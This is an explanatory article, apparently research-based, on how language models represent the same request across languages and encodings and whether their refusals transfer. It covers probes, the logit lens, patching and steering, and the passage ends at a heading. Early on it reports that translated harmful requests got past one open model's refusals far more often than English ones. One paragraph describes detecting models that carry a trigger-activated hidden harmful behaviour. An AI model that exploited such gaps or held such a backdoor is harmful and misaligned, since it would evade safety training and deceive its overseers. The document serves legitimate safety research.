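# How language models represent the same request across languages, scripts and encodings, and whether refusal follows

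## What does a language model do with a request before it answers?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. Their developers train them to help with most requests and to refuse some, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A person can write the same request in English or Swahili, in a language's usual script or another one, or in an encoding, which is a rule-based rewriting that keeps the message but changes its characters. For example, programmers use an encoding called Base64 to pack data into letters and digits, and it turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=".

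Current models can answer questions in many of these forms or decode them. On Global-MMLU, a broad exam in 42 languages, Claude Fable 5.2 keeps 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, according to Anthropic's product documentation page *Multilingual support*. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 Base64 messages, respectively. Refusal is less consistent. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested a set of open models on harmful requests. Olmo 3.1 answered none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translated variants, while Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed below 1% in both cases. These figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show that any one model fully understands a request but fails to refuse it. They do show that a developer can infer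 little about a model's refusals in Swahili from a good exam score in Swahili.

### From text to internal states

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). A common English word is often a single token, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a fairly small model such as CodeLlama-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries.

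These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (a small network that works on each position separately) transforms what is there. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, the state after layer ℓ is

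h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that attention and the perceptrons have added in layers 1 to ℓ),

where h_0 is the vector at the start. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an internal state, or activation.

Attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The last token of a request is therefore the first position that can reflect the whole request, and researchers often take their measurements there or just after it. After the final layer, an "unembedding" step turns the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Some models, including Gemma 4, can write a reasoning trace before the reply, where they can translate or decode the request. Without a reasoning trace, any recognition of the request before the first word of the reply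 has to happen inside the layers.

### Pretraining and safety training

The behaviour of the layers depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages, code and other documents, without being told what to refuse. Post-training uses far less data, made up of instructions paired with good replies and comparisons between better and worse replies. Some of this data concerns harmful requests.

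*Apertus* (2025) describes both phases for an open model built by Swiss researchers. They pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, and their post-training data covered 149. In the last stage, the model produced ten replies to each prompt, a second model scored them, and the researchers adjusted Apertus towards the replies with high scores. For controversial topics, the scorer was a language model that rated each reply from 1 to 9 against a charter of eleven articles, one of which calls for refusing harmful requests.

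A model learns a language or an encoding when enough of it appears in the pretraining data, but it learns to refuse from examples that developers choose. Neuwinger and colleagues describe existing safety datasets as heavily centred on English. Whether refusal extends to languages, scripts and encodings that the examples don't cover depends partly on how the model represents them internally.

### When are two states the same?

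An internal state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and the projection of a state onto a direction is how far along the line the state lies. Much of the research on refusal assumes that models store at least some concepts as directions, so that a larger projection means the concept is more strongly present. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. They report good evidence that it holds for some concepts, but also report counterexamples.

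A made-up model with three coordinates can show how the measurements work. The first coordinate stands for language (positive for English, negative for French), the second for topic (positive for cooking, negative for astronomy) and the third for the type of question. The English question "How do I boil an egg?" has the state (5, 2, 1), and its French version has (−5, 2, 1).

The usual way to compare two states is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. To compute it, multiply the states coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors. Here both lengths are √30, so

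cosine = (5 × −5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√30 × √30) = −20/30 ≈ −0.67.

On this measure the question and its translation point in largely opposite directions. An English question about astronomy, at (5, −2, 1), is much closer to the English egg question, with a cosine of 22/30, or 0.73.

Suppose the average English question lies at (5, 0, 0) and the average French one at (−5, 0, 0). Subtracting each language's average from its own questions turns both versions of the egg question into (0, 2, 1), so their cosine is exactly 1. The astronomy question becomes (0, −2, 1), and its cosine with the egg question falls to −0.6. The model itself is unchanged by this calculation. The two versions of the egg question have different whole states, but the parts that carry topic and question type are identical, so "the same internal state" has no meaning until one specifies what is being compared. The language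 coordinate matters too, since the model needs it to reply in French.

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) found something similar in XLM-R, an older model that fills in missing words in 100 languages. After the researchers subtracted each language's average, the states for 88 languages occupied similar regions of the middle layers. When they moved states from one language's average to another's and confined them to the new language's region, the share of predicted tokens that belonged to the new language rose from 10% to 47%. In the toy model, the corresponding move is to add (−10, 0, 0) to the English question, which gives the French one exactly.

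The toy model oversimplifies by keeping topic on the same coordinate in both languages. Suppose instead that the French states had their topic and question-type coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, so that the French egg question sat at (−5, −1, 2). Distances among the French questions would still match those among the English ones, so every question would have the same neighbours in both languages. But even with the averages subtracted, the cosine between the egg question and its translation would be 0. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, use "similarity" for shared neighbours and "alignment" for shared coordinates. Refusal needs something like alignment. If training has tied refusal to one direction in English, a French request can trigger it by that route only if French states use that direction too.

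Real texts bring a further complication, which is that a sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens. A common remedy, used in *LinguaMap* (2026) among others, is to average the states of all tokens in each text, layer by layer, and take the cosine of the two averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show what is wrong with this. The states in a language model share a large common component, so that two random ones often have a cosine above 0.5. Averaging over more tokens cancels out what varies and leaves the common component standing. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens they derive

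expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)),

where ρ measures the varying part against the common part. In their simulation with random vectors ρ is about 41. At that value two unrelated texts of ten tokens each would score about 0.20, and two of a hundred tokens about 0.71, with no content in common in either case. In the language model Mistral-7B, length differences accounted for 23% of the variation in cosine between English and French sentences and 33% between English and German.

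Mitra and Kumar's result means that a cosine of 0.8 between translations is hard to interpret without the cosine for unrelated sentences of the same lengths. They still find strong convergence between languages with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole sets of token states without averaging them first. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) cautions that a high cosine does not guarantee that the model is using the same facts in both languages.

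### Reading a state

Researchers often find the direction for a property by taking a difference of means, which is the average state for one group of prompts minus the average for another. In the toy model, English minus French gives the language direction, (10, 0, 0). Similarly, the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones gives a harmfulness direction. But if most of the harmful prompts were in English and most of the harmless ones in French, the "harmfulness" direction would largely be the language direction.

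A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to read one property from a model's internal states. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, which amounts to projecting them onto a learned direction. Researchers often report the quality of a harmfulness probe as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every French prompt scored five points below its English counterpart, the AUROC within French would be the same as within English, but a cut-off tuned on English could let harmful French prompts through.

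Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden harmful behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A probe built from the difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, although none of the prompts used to build it contained the trigger.

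A successful probe shows that the information is present in the state, but not that the model uses it. The property may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may have learned something that correlates with it, such as the length or vocabulary of the harmful prompts. One partial safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy reflects its ability to fit labels more than what the model represents.

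The logit lens, which requires no training, applies the unembedding step to a middle layer's state, as if that layer were the last, to see which token the model would predict at that point. When Lincroft and colleagues ran it on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third at layer 20 for the token "Tower". A model trained mainly on English can show English-like words in its middle layers when given Chinese text, as MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025) explains for a general audience.

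The logit lens relies on middle layers storing information in the same format as the final layer, which they don't always do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method failed to produce plausible predictions from the multilingual model BLOOM. An English word in the readout is therefore a clue to what the model's internal state contains, but weaker evidence of how the model uses it.

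### Changing a state

To learn whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change its internal states while it runs. Steering adds a direction, multiplied by some strength, to those states. If the behaviour shifts as expected, the direction has a causal effect on it. The reverse test removes a state's projection onto the direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. A refusal direction is one that makes the model refuse more when added and less when removed.

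These tests have weaknesses. Pushing the model's activations along one direction can alter several properties at once, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. If removing information from one part of the network changes nothing, the model may still rely on that information, because it can use a copy elsewhere.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first processes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and the researcher saves its states. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome". When the researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again and replaces only one state with the saved layer-20 state from "Tower",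 the prediction becomes "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" above "Paris" in that saved state, so the lens's top word did not predict the state's effect.

Researchers can also patch between languages by copying a state from a run on a French sentence into a run on an unrelated English one. If the English output then follows the content of the French sentence, the French state held that content in a form the English run could use, which cosine similarity alone cannot show.

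## Do translations of one request reach the same internal states?

Researchers often describe a language model as processing French or Chinese text in three stages. The early layers turn the tokens into concepts, the middle layers work on the concepts, and the late layers turn the result into words of the output language. If this description is right, a request and its translation should produce similar states in the middle layers, and whatever the model learned to do there with English requests could apply to French ones too.

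"Shared space" can refer to three different claims about the middle layers. In the toy model from the previous section, the question "How do I boil an egg?" had the state (5, 2, 1) in English and (−5, 2, 1) in French, with language on the first coordinate and meaning on the other two. If the space is universal, the middle layers set the language coordinate to zero, and both versions arrive at (0, 2, 1). If the space is centred on English, the French version moves to the English side, for example to (4, 2, 1), and the late layers move it back. If the space is shared but has language-specific parts, the two versions have the same meaning coordinates but keep their different language coordinates. A refusal learned in the middle layers from English examples would also cover French requests in a universal space, but in a partly shared space this would depend on which coordinates the refusal uses.

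### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether Llama-2 translates other languages into English internally. Llama-2, an older family of open models from Meta, was trained on text that was 89.7% English. One of their prompts listed four French words with Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. They applied the logit lens at every layer to the last token of the prompt. They had picked answers that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read off the probability of each version.

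In the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, the readout spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was the most probable, although neither the prompt nor the correct answer contained any English. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word was the most probable. Two smaller versions of the model showed the same pattern, as did a task in which the model filled in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

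Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts, and that English output vectors lie closer to these concepts than Chinese ones do because the model saw much more English in training. This is a weaker claim than that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese. The logit lens scores a token by taking the dot product of the state and that token's output vector, so any part of the state at right angles to the output vectors has no effect on the scores. In the middle layers, much of the state was of this kind.

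An English readout from the logit lens is compatible with a universal space as well as with one centred on English, as a toy model with made-up numbers shows. Suppose its state for the concept of an egg is (0, 2, 1), where the first coordinate represents language and a value of 0 favours no language. The output vectors are (3, 2, 1) for "egg" and (−3, 1, 0.5) for the French "œuf". The logit lens scores "egg" at 5 and "œuf" at 2.5, so the readout is English. When the late layers add −5 to the language coordinate, the scores become −10 and 17.5, and the model writes "œuf".

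The amount of English that researchers find in a model's internal states also depends on the probe they use. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several probes to the same states. These included the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns to convert a middle-layer state into the final layer's format before reading it. A third probe modelled the region where each language's states usually lie, then estimated which region a new state belonged to. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the region-based probe did. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. For Apertus, one of the most multilingual models tested, both of these probes gave English little weight in the late layers.

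Bayazit and colleagues could not say which probe was right, because nobody has an independent record of the language a state is "in". Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the model's final word, so it could read an English-like middle state as French and hide the evidence. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, moved the estimates only slightly towards English, although instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. This result was fairly stable across probes.

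### Comparing translations directly

Researchers can also compare two states directly, without asking which language either one resembles. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. At each layer, they computed the cosine between the last-token states of a sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average cosine for mismatched pairs. The subtraction corrects for the common component that raises every cosine. The length effect that Mitra and Kumar describe does not arise, because they used one token's state instead of an average over the sentence.

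Researchers tested Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, which had a more balanced mix. In all four, the internal states for translations of the same sentence were more alike than those for mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports the same middle-layer peak in every model trained for the study, including one whose training data had no added translations.

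Wu and colleagues then used the logit lens to estimate which language the internal states were closer to. When the Llama models processed Chinese, their middle layers were closer to English. When Baichuan-2 processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese, and only the final layers returned to English. The language the middle layers favour therefore depends on the training mix, and it is English only in models trained mostly on English.

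BLOOM had no clear leading language in its middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. This is weak evidence that BLOOM lacks an intermediate language, because the logit lens is known to work poorly on that model. The comparison of translations, which does not rely on the lens, still showed sharing across languages in BLOOM. More than one language can also appear at once. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied a model that takes sound clips as input, with both clips and prompts in English. Of the top readouts in its middle layers that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

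The pattern extends beyond ordinary languages. Wu and colleagues found that the state for "5+3" was similar to the state for "five plus three", and closer to the state for "two plus six" than to the states for sums with other values. At commas inside lists in Python code, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word "and", as in a prose list, before the late layers switched to the next piece of code. In a model that accepts images, the word nearest to the state for a patch of plain colour was that colour's name in up to about 20% of cases. The states for recordings and their text labels were also closer than those for mismatched pairs. These formats are common in training data, so the results may not extend to a rare cipher.

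Some languages and properties do not fit the three-stage account neatly. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) tracked questions in five languages through LLaMA3-8B. The internal states for each language started apart, came together towards the middle layers and separated again at the end, but those for Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others. In OLMo-2, another open model, Bayazit and colleagues found that languages occupied separate regions through nearly all the layers.

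*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the arrangement of colour words matched best across languages before the first layer, where the average CKA was 0.61 to 0.71. By the final layer, the average had fallen to 0.29 to 0.56, depending on the model. CKA measures what Doshi and colleagues call similarity, not alignment, so these figures do not show whether the languages share a direction for any colour.

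*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is a more direct challenge because it tests for a common direction, using probes trained to predict how hard a problem is. Probes on shallow layers transferred best to other languages, while probes on deeper layers did better within one language and worse across languages. If languages share a representation of difficulty at one depth and of word meaning at another, researchers have to measure where they share a representation of harmfulness and can't assume that it is in the middle layers.

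### Copying a concept from one language into another

Similar states could still be a by-product of training, with the model never using them. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with activation patching, mainly on Llama-2-7B.

Their first experiment used two translation prompts. The source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state of the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time:

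| Layer of the copied state | What the target run then produced |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without patching |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| after 16 | "book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied state changed the output language but not the concept. So at the last token of the prompt, the model determines the output language several layers before it determines the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues mention other research that found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

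Two explanations fit these results. The model may represent the concept of a book independently of language and then express it in Italian. Or it may have a separate German version of the concept, along with a procedure for converting German concepts into Italian words. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues built an average:

1. They wrote several source prompts that all translated the word for "book", from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, into various other languages.
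2. In each run they saved the states at the last token of the word for "book", across the layers.
3. They averaged the saved states over the source prompts, separately for each layer.
4. They ran the prompt that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese, and overwrote the states at the French word for "lemon" with these averages, from some chosen layer onwards.

When patching with the average began at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability, even higher than when the patched states came from a single source prompt. This is evidence against each language having its own version of the concept, because the average would then be a mixture that fits none of them, and the model would be expected to struggle to translate it.

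The toy model shows why averaging is informative. The English and French egg questions, (5, 2, 1) and (−5, 2, 1), average to (0, 2, 1), which preserves the meaning. If the model stored French meanings in rotated coordinates, putting the French question at (−5, −1, 2), the average would be (0, 0.5, 1.5), and the topic coordinate would drop from 2 to 0.5. With more languages, each rotated differently, even less of the meaning would survive. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the model stores each language's concepts in its own incompatible format.

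Averaging the states across languages worked better than using the state from one language, which could not happen if the states were identical. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no improvement, so what the average removed seems to be related to the source languages. It could be a language-specific part of the state, or the different double meanings that a word has in each language. Either way, the result fits a shared space with language-specific parts better than a strictly universal one.

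Dumas and colleagues also patched the averages into prompts that ask for a definition, and the model wrote definitions about as good as, or better than, those it gave when asked directly. The main findings held in six other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. All the tests used simple words, mostly for things that can be drawn. A harmful request is usually harmful because of how its words combine, and these experiments did not test whether that kind of meaning carries over as well.

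Wu and colleagues obtained causal evidence with steering. They computed a direction from the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This direction shifted the sentiment about as well as directions computed from Spanish or Chinese words. In another test, the model was about to complete "4=1+" with 3. They added a direction from "three" to "two", computed from English sentences, and the model wrote 2 instead, followed by "+1" to make the sum correct. At the best steering strength, this worked in more than 90% of cases.

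### Tracing the computation in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, computes its answers. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces the perceptrons with 30 million "features", each of which is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "opposites". This let them trace which features influence which others on the way to an answer.

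Researchers gave the model the same sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". In each language, features for "opposite" and "small" led to features for "large". Separate features tracked the language of the text, using cues such as the style of the opening quotation mark, and selected the right word for "large". Of the 27 features that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three.

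To check the diagrams, they intervened on the original model:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using.
- They replaced features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
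- They replaced the features that track language, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

The first swap required about six times the features' normal strength, so it shows what the model can do with these features when they are unusually strong. The researchers also say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes.

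The shared features for "large" acted more directly on English words, while other languages depended more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) returned to this question with the newer Claude 4.5 models and a different readout, the Jacobian lens. For each vocabulary token, this lens estimates how much a small change in an internal state would raise or lower the chance that the model produces that token now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Unlike the logit lens, it does not require middle and final layers to store information in the same format.

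When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its middle layers showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers swapped the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". So the English readout was connected to something the model used, but the swap can't establish whether that was an English word or a shared concept that lies close to one. Wendler and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the logit lens.

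A related experiment shows that a model can hold information about language in more than one way. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language and left the continuations largely unaffected. Changing the part of a state that a lens can read may therefore leave other language-dependent behaviour unchanged.

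*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from China. It also gives preliminary evidence that some readouts in Chinese characters, such as the phrase for "what does this mean", affect how the model processes ambiguous sentences.

### The case that models think in English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make the important choices about meaning in a space centred on English rather than in a universal concept space, and handle much of the grammar in the language of the text.

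Most of the studies above look at how a model chooses a single word. Schut and colleagues had each of four models generate 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens at an earlier layer. It often had for nouns and verbs, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B it rarely had for articles and prepositions. When Llama generated a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water" and "lake" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not.

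The share of words with an English equivalent in the readout varied a lot by model. For Mandarin it was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya, whose training covered 23 languages, had the lowest share, which fits the pattern Wu and colleagues found with Baichuan-2 and BLOOM.

These figures rely on the logit lens, so English words could be ranking first only because their output vectors lie closer to the shared concepts. Schut and colleagues therefore also tried steering the models to write about a given topic, such as animals, using directions computed from sentences in different languages. Directions from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with directions from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that directions from every language would work equally well if the space were universal.

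That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because English steering directions could work best even if every language used the same underlying direction. Researchers estimate a direction from a limited set of sentences, and a model that has seen far more English may give a cleaner estimate from English sentences. Wu and colleagues also found a smaller advantage for English directions, which worked about as well as directions estimated from the language of the text.

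Other results from Schut and colleagues support the view that languages share internal representations. Directions for the same topic from different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, and part of the remaining difference came from the language itself. When they blended the state for "The capital of Canada is" with the state for its Dutch translation, the model usually still answered correctly, but the language of the answer changed, with a tendency towards English. This is consistent with both states containing the same fact plus a separate language component.

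Schut and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile their findings with those of Wendler and Dumas. A model may contain a language-neutral version of a concept but not rely on it when it generates text. Or the tasks may differ too much, since one-word translation has a single right answer and open-ended writing has many acceptable ones. They also suggest that if a model's knowledge is not universal across languages, the model may need safety training in each language.

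### Which of the three claims fits?

A strictly universal space fits the evidence least well. Averaging produced a gain in Dumas's experiment, the steering directions have language components, and Japanese and Korean stayed partly separate in LLaMA3-8B. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that the languages in the training data can also change the concepts themselves. It compared models trained on English with models trained on English plus one of eight other languages. The second language shifted the positions of English concepts, most of all in the middle layers, even when both models were trained on the same amount of English.

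The English-centred claim reasonably describes models trained mostly on English text, as long as it means that their concepts lie closer to English words. There is much less support for the stronger claim that the model translates a request into English before processing it. That claim is hard to reconcile with readouts in several languages at once, and with grammatical words that show no English stage. If applied to language models in general, it also conflicts with Baichuan-2's lean towards Chinese. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of how models translate, similarly cites evidence that shared middle-layer states are largely independent of the mix of languages in pretraining.

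The remaining claim, that there is a shared space with language-specific parts, is compatible with nearly all the experiments. It is also the least specific of the three, because it leaves open how large the shared part is and where the language-specific parts are. Many accounts place language-specific features mainly in the first and last layers, but *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) places them "Everywhere", according to the rest of its title.

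Model families differ in how many of their features are shared across languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the fraction of features that a model uses in more than one language. The fraction was about 90% in Gemma, while in Qwen models it rose steadily with depth. Across five models, it was below 15% in 37 of the 78 combinations of model and layer. A result about shared states in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both answer well in the same languages.

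### Do larger models share more?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that sharing grows with size, and Schut and colleagues that larger models leave more room for language-specific states. Their measurements differ, as do those of the other studies that cover more than one size:

| Source | Models | What they measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights | English and Chinese words in the logit lens | Same pattern at all three sizes |
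| Wu and colleagues | Models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and with 70 billion | Leading language in the logit lens | Very similar trends |
| Dumas and colleagues | Seven models with 2 to 70 billion weights | Whether the model can use a concept averaged over languages | It can at every size |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | Overlap of active features between translations | More overlap in Haiku |
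| Schut and colleagues | Four models from different families | Words with an English equivalent in the logit lens | Varies by model |

Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active in each version. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. The overlap between translations was greatest in the middle layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, the pairs that do not share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

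Schut and colleagues counted English words in a readout, which doesn't measure whether languages share internal states. A model could stop favouring English and still represent French and Chinese in the same way, as BLOOM seems to do. Model size also explains their figures poorly, since Aya-23-35B has half as many weights as Llama-3.1-70B but had a lower share of English readouts. The number of training languages explains that difference better.

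The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The only direct comparison of shared features found more sharing in the larger of two models, but their training may have differed in other ways. The Claude 4.5 experiments show that the link between English readouts and Chinese answers persists in much more capable models, but not whether it has become stronger. The three Llama-2 models give the cleanest comparison because they were trained on the same mix of text. They show no trend with size, but this comparison measures the English readout rather than the amount of sharing.

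## Why do shared states form, and why are some languages mapped into them poorly?

Next-token prediction doesn't require a model to represent French and Chinese with shared internal states. Researchers have proposed four reasons why shared states form: languages have similar structure, they have some tokens in common, some documents mix or translate languages, and a model with limited capacity benefits from reusing what it has learned. Similar structure can give two languages the same arrangement of states without the shared coordinates that refusal needs to transfer between them. Shared tokens and mixed or translated documents help align those coordinates.

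### Similar structure, even in separate models

People write about much the same world in every language. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested whether this is enough for shared states to form by comparing models each trained on only one of nine languages. Each model had 125 million weights and learned from about a gigabyte of text. The models had no weights, vocabulary or training documents in common, and English made up at most 0.1% of the text used to train the non-English models.

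On translated sentences, the average CKA between two models was 0.78 in the last layer. When the researchers shuffled the sentences so that the pairs no longer matched, it fell to 0.17. Five larger models from different research groups gave similar figures, 0.71 and 0.18.

CKA ignores rotation, so it did not reveal that the models store the same content in different coordinates, like the rotated French questions in the toy model. For a sentence's state in one model, the nearest state in another belonged to its translation only 0.2% of the time. Fitting a single rotation to a few thousand translated sentences raised that rate to 89% on new sentences.

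The rotation also worked in a patching test. While the German model was completing "The capital of France is" in German, the researchers replaced its state for "France" with the English model's rotated state for another country. The other country's capital became more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the new state came from the German model and about 50% for random states. A rise in probability counted as success, so the model may not always have named the new capital.

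Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on artificial languages in which a tree of rules generates each sentence, with abstract content at the top and tokens at the bottom. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower rules and tokens. The best way to predict the next token is to work up from the tokens to the abstract levels and then back down, so the shared levels come in the middle of the process. In the transformers they trained, the representations of translations were also most similar in the middle layers. This held even for two transformers trained separately, one on each language.

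A probe trained on one of these languages worked on the other only if enough of the training sentences mixed the two. Without mixed sentences, more data made the two languages' representations more similar but didn't align them.

### Shared tokens as anchors

Real languages share names, numbers, punctuation and loanwords. A token that appears in two languages enters the model as the same vector in both, so it can act as an anchor for aligning their representations.

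Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, used the board game Othello to test why shared states form. They invented "languages" that each use a different token for the same move, and trained small transformers to predict the next legal move. The position on the board doesn't depend on which language records the game. A probe trained to read the board from the model's states in one language got 53% of squares right in another when the languages had no tokens in common. With one shared token it got 82%, and with two it got 97%. Pairs in which one language used several tokens per move needed four shared tokens to reach 97%.

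But aligned states weren't enough for new learning to carry over between languages. When Hua and colleagues trained the models further on games in one language, predictions in the other got worse, even with eight anchors and well-aligned states. Both languages improved only in models that answered in a single output language, whichever language the game was in. The extra training may have mostly changed how the models turn a board position into one language's tokens. If safety training mostly changes how a model writes English replies, a French request could produce the same middle-layer state as its English version and still not trigger a refusal.

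Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, studied anchors in real languages by training 24 small models, each on English plus one other language, and varying which tokens the two languages shared. They then trained each model in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in the other language. With three possible answers, guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

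| Tokens shared with English | Spanish | Arabic | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All that naturally overlap | 74.6% | 61.3% | 48.2% |
| Only the half closest in meaning | 74.0% | 61.1% | 49.3% |
| Only the half furthest apart in meaning | 74.6% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| None | 42.7% | 32.9% | 33.8% |

For Arabic, the tokens closest in meaning accounted for nearly all of the effect, although they made up only 10–20% of the text. In both Arabic and Chinese text, many of these tokens were English words. Skills transferred here, unlike in mOthello, perhaps because the task has the same three answers in every language.

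How much shared tokens help depends on the setting. Kallini and colleagues note that some earlier studies of models that fill in missing words found little benefit from shared tokens. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) found no cross-lingual effects on word prediction in Dutch-English models that shared only names and punctuation. In mOthello, four anchors make up a sixteenth of all possible moves, a far larger share than a few names make up in a real vocabulary.

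### Translated and mixed-language text

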